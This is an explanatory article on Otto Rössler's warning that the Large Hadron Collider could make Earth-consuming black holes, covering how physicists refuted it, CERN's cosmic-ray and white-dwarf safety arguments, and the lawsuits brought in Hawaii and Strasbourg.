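# Otto Rössler's Warning about Black Holes at the Large Hadron Collider, and How It Was Answered

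## Rössler's argument and the relativists' rebuttal, 2007 to 2008

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator at CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva. It sends two beams of protons or heavy nuclei in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre underground ring and collides them. CERN designed it to reach 14 teraelectronvolts (TeV, a trillion electronvolts) per proton collision, seven times the energy of its nearest rival. In 2008, as the machine neared its first run, the German chaos theorist Otto Rössler warned that it could make tiny black holes, one of which could consume the Earth within a few years.

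A black hole is a region whose gravity lets nothing out, not even light. Its boundary is the event horizon. For a mass M that does not spin, the horizon sits at the Schwarzschild radius, r_s = 2GM/c², where G is Newton's gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. This radius is about 3 kilometres for the Sun's mass and 9 millimetres for the Earth's. If gravity works as usual, the LHC cannot make a black hole. The smallest mass at which the idea of a black hole makes sense, the Planck mass, corresponds to roughly 10¹⁶ TeV, far above the LHC's 14 TeV.

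In 2001 Steven Giddings and Scott Thomas, and separately Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg, considered theories in which space has extra, hidden dimensions. In such theories gravity is far stronger at very short range than its weakness at everyday distances suggests, so the LHC's collisions might be energetic enough to make black holes. Giddings suggested a rate of one black hole per second, as Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case*, a law professor's study of the controversy.

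Physicists did not expect these holes to last. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that a black hole of mass M gives off radiation, and so loses mass, at a temperature T = ħc³/(8πGMk), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and k is Boltzmann's constant. The temperature rises as the mass falls. A hole as heavy as the Sun would be 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, far colder than the space around it and too cold for its radiation to be detected. A hole made in a collider would be extremely hot and would vanish almost at once. By 2008 nobody had observed Hawking radiation, but nearly every physicist believed in it, and CERN's 2003 safety report had relied on it to dismiss the risk from black holes. A proof that black holes do not evaporate would therefore have been a serious objection to the report's argument.

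### A horizon infinitely far away

Rössler, a physician by training, became professor of theoretical biochemistry at the University of Tübingen in 1969. He became known in 1976 for three short differential equations whose solution loops forever without repeating itself. The shape it traces, the Rössler attractor, is a standard example in chaos theory. Johnson credits him with more than 300 papers and appointments in fields from chemical engineering to theoretical physics. None of this gave him standing in gravity research, and he acknowledged that the warning "comes from a group almost devoid of credentials in the field" and might wait years for the benefit of the doubt.

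Rössler set out his argument in "Abraham-solution to Schwarzschild metric implies that CERN miniblack holes pose a planetary risk", which he submitted to a volume of collected papers in September 2007. He presented what he called the R-theorem in a companion paper. Gerhard Bruhn (2008) reprinted the central passages with his objections in *Commentary on two papers by O.E. Roessler on black holes*, and Rössler's reasoning is easy to follow from those passages.

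Rössler began with the Schwarzschild metric, the textbook solution of Einstein's equations for the space and time around a spherical mass. From it one can work out how long light takes to travel between an inner point r_i and an outer point r_o, going by the clock of someone far away:

Δt = (1/c) · [ r_o − r_i + r_s · ln( (r_o − r_s) / (r_i − r_s) ) ]

As the inner point approaches the horizon, r_i − r_s goes to zero and Δt grows without limit, which is a standard result. Rössler then multiplied Δt by c and claimed that the product was a real distance. Light near the horizon is usually said only to appear to slow down when timed from far away, but Rössler argued that it keeps its normal speed and has infinitely more space to cross. He found a precedent in the work of Max Abraham, a German physicist who in 1912 had proposed a rival to Einstein's early ideas about gravity.

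If the distance to the horizon is infinite, as Rössler claimed, his other conclusions follow. Anything falling in would take forever to arrive, even by its own clock. Hawking radiation would take forever to get out, so the hole would never evaporate and could only grow. Its electric charge would vanish as seen from outside, so it would pass through matter, including CERN's detectors, without leaving a trace.

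In an interview from early 2008, which the German magazine *Skeptiker* (2008) reprinted in part, Rössler conceded that most such holes would fly off into space. But he said that if CERN made a million a year, one would surely stay behind and circle inside the planet, now and then hitting a quark or a nucleus and swallowing it. He later specified that holes slower than 11 kilometres per second, the speed needed to escape the Earth, would stay.

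Johnson explains that such a hole would be tiny even compared with the inside of a single atom, and its gravity would be too weak to pull anything in. It could absorb only what it ran straight into, so it would consume a planet slowly this way. Drawing on his own field, Rössler argued that a hole inside matter would organise its surroundings into a "miniquasar", a tiny version of the engines at the centres of some galaxies, and then grow exponentially.

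### Four years, five years, one in six

Newspapers and critics gave different figures for the time Rössler allowed the Earth, and his own texts explain why. In the interview he started from an estimate of 50 million years, which he credited to the BBC programme *Horizon*, and said that chaos and nonlinearity cut it to 50 months. Fifty months is a little over four years, and "within four years" is what *Physicists Collide with Doomsayers* (2008) reported on the day the LHC first switched on. Another of his papers from 2008, "A Rational and Moral and Spiritual Dilemma", led Johnson to the other common figure, slightly more than five years after the first full-energy collisions. In Rössler's letter of July 2011 to the United Nations Security Council it was "perhaps 5 years", at the end of which the Earth would measure 2 centimetres across. (That part is right. It is the width of a black hole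 with the Earth's mass.)

Going from 50 million years to 50 months means a speed-up by a factor of 12 million, and Rössler gave no calculation for it in the interview. A hole made from all 14 TeV of a collision would weigh about 2.5 × 10⁻²³ kilograms, while the Earth weighs 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. Growing from the first mass to the second takes about 157 doublings, so to finish in 50 months the hole would have to double its mass roughly every ten days on average.

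Rössler later put the risk at "roughly 1:6" in the 2011 letter, calling it a game of "Russian roulette". He then halved it from 16 to 8 percent because an accident in September 2008 had left CERN running the machine at half its energy. He did not show how he derived the one in six. Six months before the letter, in his *Summary of My Scientific Results on the LHC-Induced Danger to the Planet* (2011), he had estimated the chance that the LHC would make any black holes at about 10 percent. Together, the two figures imply that if the LHC could make black holes, it would very probably destroy the Earth.

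### What the numbers say about the horizon

Rössler's error is in converting a travel time into a distance. The coordinates t and r in the Schwarzschild metric label events and don't directly give the times and distances that clocks and rulers near the hole would measure. According to Bruhn's commentary, a short ruler held at rest at r measures dr/√(1 − r_s/r), and a clock at rest there measures √(1 − r_s/r) · dt. Both corrections become extreme near the horizon, but the total ruler distance down to the horizon is finite.

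For a starting point at 2r_s, twice the radius of the horizon, the table compares Rössler's quantity with two that a local observer could measure, the distance by ruler and the time on the clock of a body dropped from rest at 2r_s.

| Height of the end point above the horizon | Light travel time, distant clock | Distance by ruler | Time on the falling body's own clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 r_s | 5.6 r_s/c | 2.10 r_s | 3.62 r_s/c |
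| 10⁻⁶ r_s | 14.8 r_s/c | 2.29 r_s | 3.64 r_s/c |
| 10⁻¹² r_s | 28.6 r_s/c | 2.30 r_s | 3.64 r_s/c |
| zero | infinite | 2.30 r_s | 3.64 r_s/c |

The exact values in the bottom row are √2 + ln(1 + √2) for the distance and √2 · (1 + π/2) for the fall. For a black hole with the Sun's mass, the fall takes about 36 millionths of a second. Only the values in the second column grow without limit. Mercator's map of the world also uses a logarithm that puts the North Pole infinitely far up the page, although people have walked to the pole.

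Rössler was right that a distant observer never sees the falling body arrive, and that light sent from the horizon itself never gets out, but Hawking knew this. His calculation uses the extreme stretching of light waves that leave from just outside the horizon, which the same logarithm describes and which sets the temperature of the radiation. When a reader challenged Rössler on this in 2011, he replied that Hawking had made "an elementary error" by letting one of a pair of virtual particles disappear behind the horizon in a finite time, which is the time given in the last column of the table.

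(Bruhn's own answer on this point is weaker than the rest of his commentary. He argued that no infinite delay exists because the time that light itself experiences is zero. That is true of all light everywhere, and it has no bearing on when the light reaches anybody.)

### Nicolai's objections, and Rössler's replies

The best-known rebuttal, about a page long, came from Hermann Nicolai, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics in Potsdam. Nicolai mainly objected that Rössler had reinterpreted well-known formulas using his own definition of "distance", which depends on the choice of coordinates. Coordinates are only labels for points, and physical facts, such as whether a black hole radiates, cannot depend on them.

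He also criticized Abraham's theory. It predicts that Mercury's orbit turns the wrong way, by a sixth of the amount Einstein's theory gives. Einstein's figure, 43 seconds of arc per century, matches observation. Abraham's theory also predicts that the Sun does not bend starlight, but astronomers have since measured this bending to one part in ten thousand. This objection counts less against Rössler than the first, because he borrowed only an interpretation from Abraham and took his equations from Einstein.

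Nicolai's last objection requires no observations. If the horizon is infinitely far away, so that nothing reaches it in a finite time, then no black hole can finish forming in a finite time either, and the LHC cannot make one. Rössler relied on the infinite distance to rule out Hawking radiation but ignored it when he assumed that a black hole could form. "This text would not pass the referee process in a serious journal", Nicolai concluded, and according to *Skeptiker*, the colleagues at his institute he discussed the paper with all agreed. Johnson reports that two major journals did turn down Rössler's work.

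Nicolai then wrote a second document with his colleague Domenico Giulini, "On the Arguments of O.E. Rössler". It concluded that the argument "is not valid; the argument is not self-consistent", which CERN later quoted. It also tested Rössler's distance by treating it as the geometry of space around a mass and calculating how planets would move. The resulting orbits were wrong.

Rössler's reply to this is scattered over blog posts and comments, mostly from 2011. In an exchange on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog, under the post *Professor Hermann Nicolai Singlehandedly Guarantees the Planet's Survival* (2011), readers pressed him to calculate the orbits himself, and he declined. He said that Giulini and Nicolai had refuted a three-dimensional theorem he had never stated, since his own covered only one dimension. He also said that an anonymous writer known as "Ich" had proved them wrong before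 they published, by finding the correct three-dimensional version, and that Nicolai no longer upheld the criticism. Other commenters objected that "Ich" had rejected Rössler's conclusions. In the same exchange, Rössler called his result an "admittedly mathematically equivalent re-formulation of the Schwarzschild metric".

That last remark exposes a contradiction. Rössler needed his reformulation to be equivalent to Einstein's theory when people asked about Mercury, but to be a new theory when they asked about CERN. If it is equivalent, it predicts the same orbits and the same Hawking radiation, because only the names have changed. If it is not, it is a new theory of gravity, and the observed orbits of the planets count against it.

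The refutation removes one bad reason for doubting that black holes evaporate, but it doesn't prove that they do, and there were better reasons for doubt. The mathematician Adam Helfer had argued in 2003 that the prediction rests on dubious assumptions. A year later William Unruh, whose work had helped to establish the prediction, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real black holes emit Hawking radiation "remains an open question". Unruh told the *New York Times* that critics of the LHC had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for the holes not to evaporate. Because of the remaining doubts, CERN wanted a safety argument that would also hold for stable black holes.

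### How CERN and the German physicists dealt with him

By his own account, Rössler corresponded in the first months of 2008 with Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five physicists in CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG), and had sent him his last two preprints by 28 May. In April he called publicly for a "scientific safety conference". The group's report came out in June and does not mention him. Years later, Rössler guessed that so many committees had to approve the report that nothing new could be added after the end of March. He called this red tape that only looked like fraud, a milder judgment than most of what he wrote about CERN.

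Johnson found that CERN's scientists never answered Rössler's papers formally and chose not to cite him in their later work on safety. CERN worried about how a direct reply would look, so it arranged for Nicolai to comment and posted the comments on a website about the laboratory's environmental record, away from its science and safety pages. A later version of CERN's main safety page, *The safety of the LHC*, does however name Rössler, "who has a medical degree and was formerly a chaos theorist". It also links to Nicolai and Giulini and quotes Bruhn.

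On 1 August 2008 KET, the committee that represents Germany's particle physicists, issued a statement with a press release, *Experten bestätigen* (2008). The statement is blunter than anything CERN published about Rössler. The committee declared that his claims rest on assumptions already refuted, contradict themselves and conflict with measurements. Its chairman, Peter Mättig, said that physicists could "guarantee" the LHC's safety. KET relied on Nicolai for the relativity and on LSAG for the rest, and called both independent, although LSAG's members were CERN theorists. The statement therefore shows that German particle physicists supported the rebuttal, but it is not a further check of the argument.

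The German parliament's research service looked into the matter the same summer. In *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN*, Lübbert (2008) concluded that in all likelihood there was no concrete danger.

In 2008, people who knew the subject publicly answered the substance of Rössler's argument. They were not CERN's own scientists and did not publish their answer in a journal, and Rössler used this to support his case for years.

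### After 2008

Nicolai met Rössler in Potsdam in March 2009. According to an e-mail that a blog reader later posted under Nicolai's name, they talked for about four hours. The e-mail added that Nicolai had agreed to the meeting only because Rössler wanted it and to show that experts had heard him out, and that there was no need for another. By Rössler's account, Nicolai raised the strong objection that the theory implied electric charge is not conserved. Rössler took this as a discovery rather than a sign of a mistake. He had a finished answer the next morning and developed it into the "Telemach theorem", named after time (T), length (L), mass (M) and charge (Ch), which it holds all change with gravity. By December 2011, in *The CERN-Nicolai Coverup*, he was calling several standard descriptions of black holes and a basic law of electricity "unphysical", and holding Nicolai chiefly responsible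 for an "assault on our planet".

In March 2010, The Register's *'The LHC will implode the Moon or PUT OUT THE SUN'* reported that Rössler now thought the holes would probably leave the Earth unharmed, but worried that they might then be captured elsewhere and start absorbing matter there. CERN's defenders argued that neutron stars are dense enough to trap such holes, yet still exist. Rössler answered that a hole would sink into the star's frictionless core and stop growing. He admitted that the theory behind this was "not my closest field" and asked for a specialist to check it.

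Rössler appealed to courts, to the Security Council and to Hawking, each time asking to be proved wrong. In January 2011 he wrote that a single refutation would remove the danger and that he would gladly look a fool. He also regretted using phrases like "risk of planetocaust" because he thought they had put people off. But he treated every refutation he received as withdrawn or aimed at something he had not said. In a later post, *I herewith Challenge my 11 CERN-supporting Colleagues*, he gave eleven physicists whom CERN had quoted, including Nicolai and Hawking, eleven days to disprove Telemach or be accused of supporting terrorism. One of the eleven, Vitaly Ginzburg, had already died. An anonymous commenter claimed to have refereed the Telemach paper for a physics journal and rejected it; Rössler replied that he had never received such a report. On Christmas Eve 2013 Rössler (2013) was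 still deriving the same changes of size, mass and charge from Einstein's thought experiment about a rocket.

The five-year period that began with the LHC's first high-energy collisions in 2010 ended in 2015. Rössler died in Tübingen on 5 October 2026, aged 86. Südwest Presse's *Nachruf auf Otto E. Rössler* (2026) describes him as for a time the university's most famous scientist, and recounts that the university banned him from its premises, that he narrowly escaped prison and that he later quarrelled with Stephen Hawking. The quarrel seems to have been one-sided. Rössler told an interviewer in 2010 that he had written to Hawking to explain the mistake and had received no reply, and he tried again with an open letter in January 2011.

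## CERN's safety case, 2003 to 2009

In 1999, physicists who assessed an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York, called an accelerator strong enough to make dangerous black holes "a pipe dream". The 2001 papers on extra dimensions ended that argument, so CERN asked six physicists for a new study. Blaizot, Iliopoulos and four colleagues (2003) conceded in *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* that black holes "will be produced" under the new theories. They still saw no "conceivable risk" (quoted in Johnson), because the holes would evaporate at once.

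By the end of 2004 Helfer, Unruh and Schützhold had all questioned this. One problem is that Hawking's derivation traces the outgoing radiation back to the horizon, where its waves become so short that nobody trusts existing physics to describe them. In the abstract of a 2007 talk, which Johnson quotes, Unruh called the derivation "nonsense" for this reason, but judged the effect "almost certainly right" because fluid models, in which sound takes the place of light, give the same radiation. This explains his complaint about the LHC's critics, who took his doubts about the proof as doubts that the radiation exists.

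Peskin (2008), in *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?*, added that Unruh and Schützhold's model without radiation breaks Lorentz invariance, the rule that physics looks the same to every steadily moving observer. This is conceivable near the Planck energy, but Peskin considered it completely excluded at the LHC's energies.

Another argument for decay doesn't depend on Hawking's calculation. In quantum theory, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conserved quantity, such as electric charge, forbids it. A black hole made from two quarks has no conserved quantity that the quarks lacked, so it can turn back into them, and it should do so in roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Together, these arguments are strong evidence for decay, but they are still theoretical.

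### The cosmic-ray argument

In 2007, with the LHC nearly built and the public asking questions, CERN's management set up LSAG to go over the ground again. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, based their case on collisions that happen anyway. Cosmic rays are protons and heavier nuclei that arrive from space, some with far more energy than any accelerator can give them. Not all of that energy counts, though. When a fast proton hits one at rest, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, and only a part, E_cm, can make new particles:

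E_cm² ≈ 2 · E · m_p c²

Here E is the cosmic ray's energy and m_p c² is the energy in a proton's mass, 0.00094 TeV. To match the LHC's collision energy of 14 TeV, the cosmic ray needs E = 14² / (2 × 0.00094), or about 104,000 TeV. That is about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, roughly 15,000 times the energy of a single LHC proton. The most energetic cosmic rays on record reach 10²⁰ electronvolts.

About a quarter of a million cosmic rays with energies above 10¹⁷ electronvolts hit the Earth every second. The LHC produces collisions faster, at about a billion per second in each of its two main detectors, but cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth for 4.5 billion years. Ellis and colleagues calculated that more than 3 × 10²² such cosmic rays have struck it, while about 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each detector over the machine's planned life.

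The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, a review by the outside scientists who advise CERN's council, gives the number of natural cosmic-ray collisions in units of complete LHC programmes. The Earth has undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 programmes and the Sun about a billion. Across the universe, the equivalent of another 3 × 10¹³ programmes takes place every second.

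Some feared accidents can be ruled out simply because cosmic rays have long produced similar collisions without causing them. If a collision could tip empty space into a lower-energy state, the damage would spread wherever it began and however fast the debris was moving. The argument is weaker for black holes because their speed matters. Two LHC protons meet head-on and their momenta nearly cancel, so a black hole could emerge slowly, whereas one made by a cosmic ray would carry the ray's momentum. A 14 TeV black hole made by a cosmic ray would have a Lorentz factor (its total energy divided by the energy in its mass) of at least 7,500, which puts it less than 3 metres per second below the speed of light. To stay inside the Earth, it would have to slow to below 11 kilometres per second.

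A black hole made by a cosmic ray would stop inside the Earth if it had an electric charge. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*, calculated that the Earth stops charged holes of up to about 7 TeV and that the Sun stops much heavier ones. Most holes would start out charged, because they form from charged quarks. But a neutral hole, which Peskin calls "slippery", would be a thousandth the size of an atomic nucleus and would collide with something only about once as it crossed the Earth. The Earth's survival is therefore little evidence that neutral holes are harmless. Most neutral holes made at the LHC would also escape, but a few might be slow enough to stay.

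### What a dangerous hole would need

Giddings had helped start research on black hole production at colliders in 2001, and Mangano was a member of LSAG. Their paper contains the main technical argument in CERN's safety case. They begin by assuming, for the sake of argument, that the usual reassurances are wrong.

An LHC black hole could threaten the Earth only if gravity became strong at a few TeV, which requires extra dimensions. The hole would also have to survive, contrary to both Hawking's calculation and the general argument for decay. And it would have to lose its charge, since the Earth and the Sun would already have been collecting charged holes harmlessly for billions of years. A charged hole loses its charge through the Schwinger mechanism, in which the electric field around it creates pairs of particles. The physics is nearly the same as that of Hawking radiation, and Giddings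 and Mangano knew of no consistent theory that included one without the other. But they noted that the Schwinger mechanism works entirely outside the horizon, while Hawking radiation involves both sides of it. They therefore allowed for a hole that lost its charge but did not evaporate, and examined how fast it would grow.

A hole moving at speed v through matter of density ρ sweeps out a thin cylinder, and its mass grows as

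dM/dt = π r² ρ v

where r is the capture radius. This is larger than the horizon. While the hole is smaller than an atom, r is the distance at which its pull overcomes the electrical forces holding a nucleus in place. Once r exceeds the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, matter flows in like a fluid, at a rate that depends on its density and on the speed of sound in it.

What matters most is how far the strong gravity reaches. Beyond a crossover distance, a few times the size of the extra dimensions, gravity goes back to its ordinary feeble self. If the crossover lies well outside the atom, the hole feeds quickly. If it lies inside, the hole is still tiny when it has to start relying on ordinary gravity, and its growth almost stalls. With more extra dimensions each one is smaller, so the growth time depends on the total number of dimensions, counting time as one:

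| Dimensions of spacetime | Shortest growth time in the Earth | Matter needed to stop a 14 TeV hole made by a cosmic ray |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (an extreme, finely tuned case) | about 300,000 years | 0.7 × 10¹⁵ g/cm² |
| 6 | tens of thousands of years | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ g/cm² |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | 20 × 10¹⁵ g/cm² |
| 8 | about 100 billion years | 40 × 10¹⁵ g/cm² |

These times are lower limits because Giddings and Mangano assumed that the hole always moves at the Earth's escape speed, that it swallows every captured nucleus whole and that rock offers no more resistance than a liquid. Even the shortest is thousands of times longer than Rössler's 50 months. With eight or more dimensions, the hole would weigh only about 100,000 tonnes after 100 billion years, long after the Sun has died.

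With five or six spacetime dimensions, the estimated time for a black hole to consume the Earth could be as short as tens of thousands of years. Giddings and Mangano did not rely on slow growth as a safety argument in these cases, calling such times "too short to provide comfortable constraints".

### Eight white dwarfs

They needed an object in space that would stop black holes that pass easily through matter, and that those holes would then destroy quickly. A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, with about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. Whether a hole stops depends on the amount of matter in its path, which the last column of the table gives in grams per square centimetre. A line through the centre of the Earth crosses about 10¹⁰, tens of thousands of times too little even in the easiest case. A line through a white dwarf of one solar mass crosses 13 × 10¹⁵,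 enough to stop a hole if there are five or six dimensions. At 1.1 solar masses the figure is 21 × 10¹⁵, just enough for seven.

As the hole passes through the star, it absorbs some particles and deflects others with its gravity. Both effects slow it until the star's gravity traps it. The hole then grows much faster than it would in the Earth, by a factor of about 19,000 in the later stages. In five or six dimensions, it would consume the star within a few thousand years of being trapped, and in seven dimensions, within 80 million years.

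Many white dwarfs are unsuitable because they have strong magnetic fields. A charged cosmic ray radiates energy as it crosses the field, and in a strong enough field its energy would fall below the equivalent of an LHC collision before it hit the surface. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked for stars with fields below a few hundred thousand gauss (the Earth's is about half a gauss), along with a mass near the Sun's or above and an age of at least 100 million years. They listed eight such stars, with masses from 0.97 to 1.25 times the Sun's and ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years.

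They also had to show that cosmic rays would make enough black holes there. The most energetic cosmic rays may be iron nuclei rather than protons, and because an iron nucleus divides its energy among 56 particles, fewer of the collisions would reach 14 TeV. Even if all of them were iron, a suitable star would catch more than 5,000 black holes in 10 million years.

Only eight white dwarfs support this half of the argument, but in the five- and six-dimensional cases, where they are needed, they have outlived their predicted destruction by at least tens of millions of years. The mass of the oldest is disputed, and a second measurement makes it lighter, but this matters little because a white dwarf of one solar mass has twice the stopping power required in six dimensions. The two halves of the argument also overlap, since the slow growth on Earth covers crossover distances up to about 20 nanometres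 and the white dwarfs cover everything above 1.5 nanometres.

Neutron stars give a further bound. They are so dense that they would stop a black hole almost at once, and a single hole would destroy the star within about ten million years, even with eleven dimensions. But their magnetic fields, of about 100 million gauss or more, keep out most of the useful cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano found two ways around this problem. If the neutron star has a companion, cosmic rays can hit the companion and make neutral holes there, which then cross to the neutron star unaffected by its field. This works if a fair share of the cosmic rays are protons. The holes could also come from high-energy neutrinos, which have no charge, though in 2008 no experiment had been sensitive enough to measure the expected flux. Because of these assumptions, Giddings and Mangano rely more on the white dwarfs.

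### Who checked it

Ellis and colleagues concluded that there is "no basis for any concerns" about anything the LHC might make. This finding was not really independent. LSAG's members were CERN theorists, although Johnson points out that a later version of the report dropped the CERN affiliation of one of them, Igor Tkachev. Another member, Mangano, wrote the paper that the black-hole section depends on with Giddings. Giddings had no post at CERN while he worked on it, but CERN had already granted him a visiting position, which he held in 2009. Even the 2003 group, which CERN calls independent, had a CERN physicist among its six members.

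CERN's Scientific Policy Committee provided the outside check by appointing a panel of five, including Gerard 't Hooft, a Nobel laureate who had long worked on the quantum theory of black holes. The panel endorsed LSAG's conclusions, and all 20 members of the full committee agreed. The panel's four-page report contains no calculations of its own, so it shows that competent people read and accepted the argument, but not that anyone redid it. The committee noted that the white-dwarf argument holds for the LHC but that much more powerful colliders would need further work.

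Johnson rightly noticed that the stated confidence rose at each step. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance", LSAG no "conceivable" danger, and the committee excluded "any possibility" of one. The simplification got worse in public. In a September press release, CERN (2008) quoted its director general calling any suggestion of risk "pure fiction" and its chief scientist pointing out that, after 100,000 natural LHC programmes, "the planet still exists". CERN's own experts had found that argument inadequate for neutral black holes. Giddings and Mangano's paper does rely on the Sun for charged black holes, so Johnson goes too far when he faults the committee for citing the Sun as evidence because the paper supposedly never relied on it.

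Physicists outside CERN came to the same view. *Physical Review D* published the paper in August 2008, and Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker ruled out the danger with similar arguments in *Exclusion of black hole disaster scenarios at the LHC* (2009). Perhaps the most useful endorsement came from a critic who searched the *Physical Review D* paper for errors and wrote that he found none of its technical conclusions incorrect.

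### Plaga's challenge

Rainer Plaga, a German astrophysicist who had become a civil servant, objected to CERN's starting assumptions. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, Plaga (2008) pointed out that CERN had considered holes that evaporate at once and holes that never radiate, but nothing in between. He used a model that Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms had published in 2002, in which a small hole radiates only weakly and the radiation increases as the hole grows.

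In Plaga's worked example, a hole trapped in the Earth reaches a mass of about one kilogram within a few thousandths of a second. It then stops growing, because its radiation pushes matter away as fast as its gravity pulls matter in. From then on it emits a steady 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equal to 12 megatons of TNT every second and over a thousand times the heat flowing out of the Earth. A white dwarf with the same hole inside would look normal, because the extra light would be about 10,000 times weaker than the star's own. If Plaga was right, the survival of white dwarfs would prove nothing about holes of this kind.

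Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied less than three weeks later, in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, that the power of Hawking radiation depends on the size of the hole. Plaga's hole was about 10⁻⁷ metres across, and at that size the standard formula gives a tenth of a microwatt, so his figure was too high by a factor of 10²³. They said he had mistakenly put the hole's mass into a formula that holds only for ordinary four-dimensional gravity, in which a one-kilogram hole is about twenty orders of magnitude smaller. This is a strong objection, because Plaga's premise was that his holes radiate less than Hawking predicted, and his figure has them radiating far more. Plaga denied any inconsistency and answered in an appendix to a later version of his paper.

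Plaga also made an argument that the reply doesn't mention. Giddings and Mangano had assumed that a black hole weighs at least three times the energy at which gravity becomes strong, because nobody can reliably calculate how lighter holes behave. Plaga objected that this is no reason to leave lighter holes out of a safety study. They might interact so weakly that they pass through white dwarfs as well. His objection is fair and exposes a gap in the proof. It is less clear that the gap implies a danger, because a hole that barely interacts with a white dwarf should also be slow to start absorbing matter from the Earth, though neither side worked out how slow.

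Plaga suggested raising the collider's energy in small steps, and something like this happened anyway after the accident of September 2008. In 2009 Casadio and Harms, whose model Plaga had used, returned to the question with Sergio Fabi. Johnson reports that they built on their earlier work to argue against the possibility of catastrophic black hole growth at the LHC.

### Searches at the LHC

Physicists at the LHC have searched for black holes, mostly by looking for the burst of energetic particles that an evaporating one would leave. In 2018 the team running CMS, one of the two main detectors, reported no sign of them in collisions at 13 TeV and ruled out masses up to about 10 TeV in some models. A stable, neutral black hole would leave no such burst, so this search did not directly test for the kind people feared.

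A different search looked for collisions that lose energy into extra dimensions, as some should if gravity is strong at LHC energies. In 2021 the team at ATLAS, the other main detector, reported no such loss. In six-dimensional spacetime, where black holes would grow fastest, this result means that gravity cannot become strong below about 11 TeV. By the three-times rule, the lightest black hole would then weigh over 30 TeV, more than twice what the LHC can supply. Plaga's lighter black holes would still need most of the machine's energy to go into a single collision between two quarks, which almost never happens.

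The collider has never quite reached its design energy of 14 TeV. It ran at 13 TeV from 2015 and at 13.6 TeV from 2022, and CERN plans to shut it down from the middle of 2026 until 2030. The upgraded machine is meant to deliver about ten times as many collisions as the original plan. The cosmic-ray collisions that have already occurred on Earth would then be equivalent to about 10,000 LHC programmes, instead of 100,000.

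## Lawsuits and public alarm, 2008 to 2012

Two men in Hawaii went to court to stop the LHC three months before CERN published its new safety report. They and later opponents had trouble finding anyone to sue. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation, and its treaties give it immunity from the courts of its member states. Its opponents therefore sued the governments that paid for the machine or had a vote in running it, and the judges spent much of their time considering whether those governments were responsible for it.

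### Hawaii

Walter Wagner, whom Tan describes as a nuclear physicist and former nuclear safety officer, had already sued twice to stop RHIC and failed. On 21 March 2008 he and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer living in Hawaii, sued the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the American accelerator laboratory Fermilab and CERN. They wanted the LHC kept off until four months after CERN published its new safety review, and permanently unless someone showed it to be reasonably safe. They feared black holes, strangelets (hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert every nucleus on Earth into the same kind of matter) and magnetic monopoles (hypothetical particles with only one magnetic pole).

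The federal court needed a federal law to rule on, and the only candidate was the National Environmental Policy Act. It requires government agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment. Wagner and Sancho also cited two European policy documents, but these do not bind American agencies, and the judge, Helen Gillmor, dismissed that part of the case at the hearing. The case therefore depended on whether the United States was involved enough in the LHC to make it a "major Federal action".

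On 26 September 2008, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* for lack of jurisdiction. U.S. agencies had paid $531 million of the LHC's $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9 percent, and in earlier cases courts had found shares of 10, 6 and 1.6 percent too small to make a project federal. Judge Gillmor did not count money budgeted for running the LHC, because the agencies had not yet irrevocably committed it. She also considered how much control the Americans had. They had helped to build 38 of some 1,890 magnets and two of the four detectors, but they had no vote on CERN's council. An accident earlier in September had already stopped the LHC before the ruling.

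Gillmor wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but that Congress had not passed the Act so that people could hold it in federal court, and that they should take it to politicians instead. She never reached the part of the Act about environmental effects, so the possibility that the project might destroy the Earth did not affect her decision, and she treated it the same way as the logging road in one of her precedents. Winning would have gotten Wagner and Sancho little more than a document, because the Act only requires agencies to study the consequences of what they do.

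Three physicists, including the Nobel laureates Sheldon Glashow and Frank Wilczek, submitted a brief to Gillmor's court. Wilczek had co-written the 1999 safety review of RHIC. The three submitted a second brief on appeal, partly because the plaintiffs had misread the first as support for their case, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), the advocacy group that filed it.

On 24 August 2010, in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Anyone who sues in a federal court must show a credible threat of injury, that the defendant's conduct is linked to the injury, and that winning would probably remedy it. The court found that Wagner had shown none of these. It described his injury as a "speculative fear of future harm". The American government did not control CERN, so "the alleged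 injury, destruction of the earth, is in no way attributable" to its failure to write an impact statement. CERN, which did control the machine, was not a party to the case because Wagner and Sancho had never properly served it. The remark about speculative fear is the closest the American judges came to an opinion on the danger, and they made it without discussing any physics.

### Strasbourg and the switch-on

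On 26 August 2008, two weeks before the LHC's first run, a group of physicists, professors and students, mostly from Germany and Austria, filed a complaint with the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Science 2.0's *Suit Alleges CERN in Violation of Human Rights* credits the legal argument to Adrian Hollaender, a professor of international law. Swissinfo's *Scientists throw spanner into Big Bang machine* reported that Rössler belonged to the group, and some accounts call him its leader. The complainants argued that the LHC violated the right to life and that its risk analysis had not followed the usual rules. They told reporters they hoped to start a debate about such experiments.

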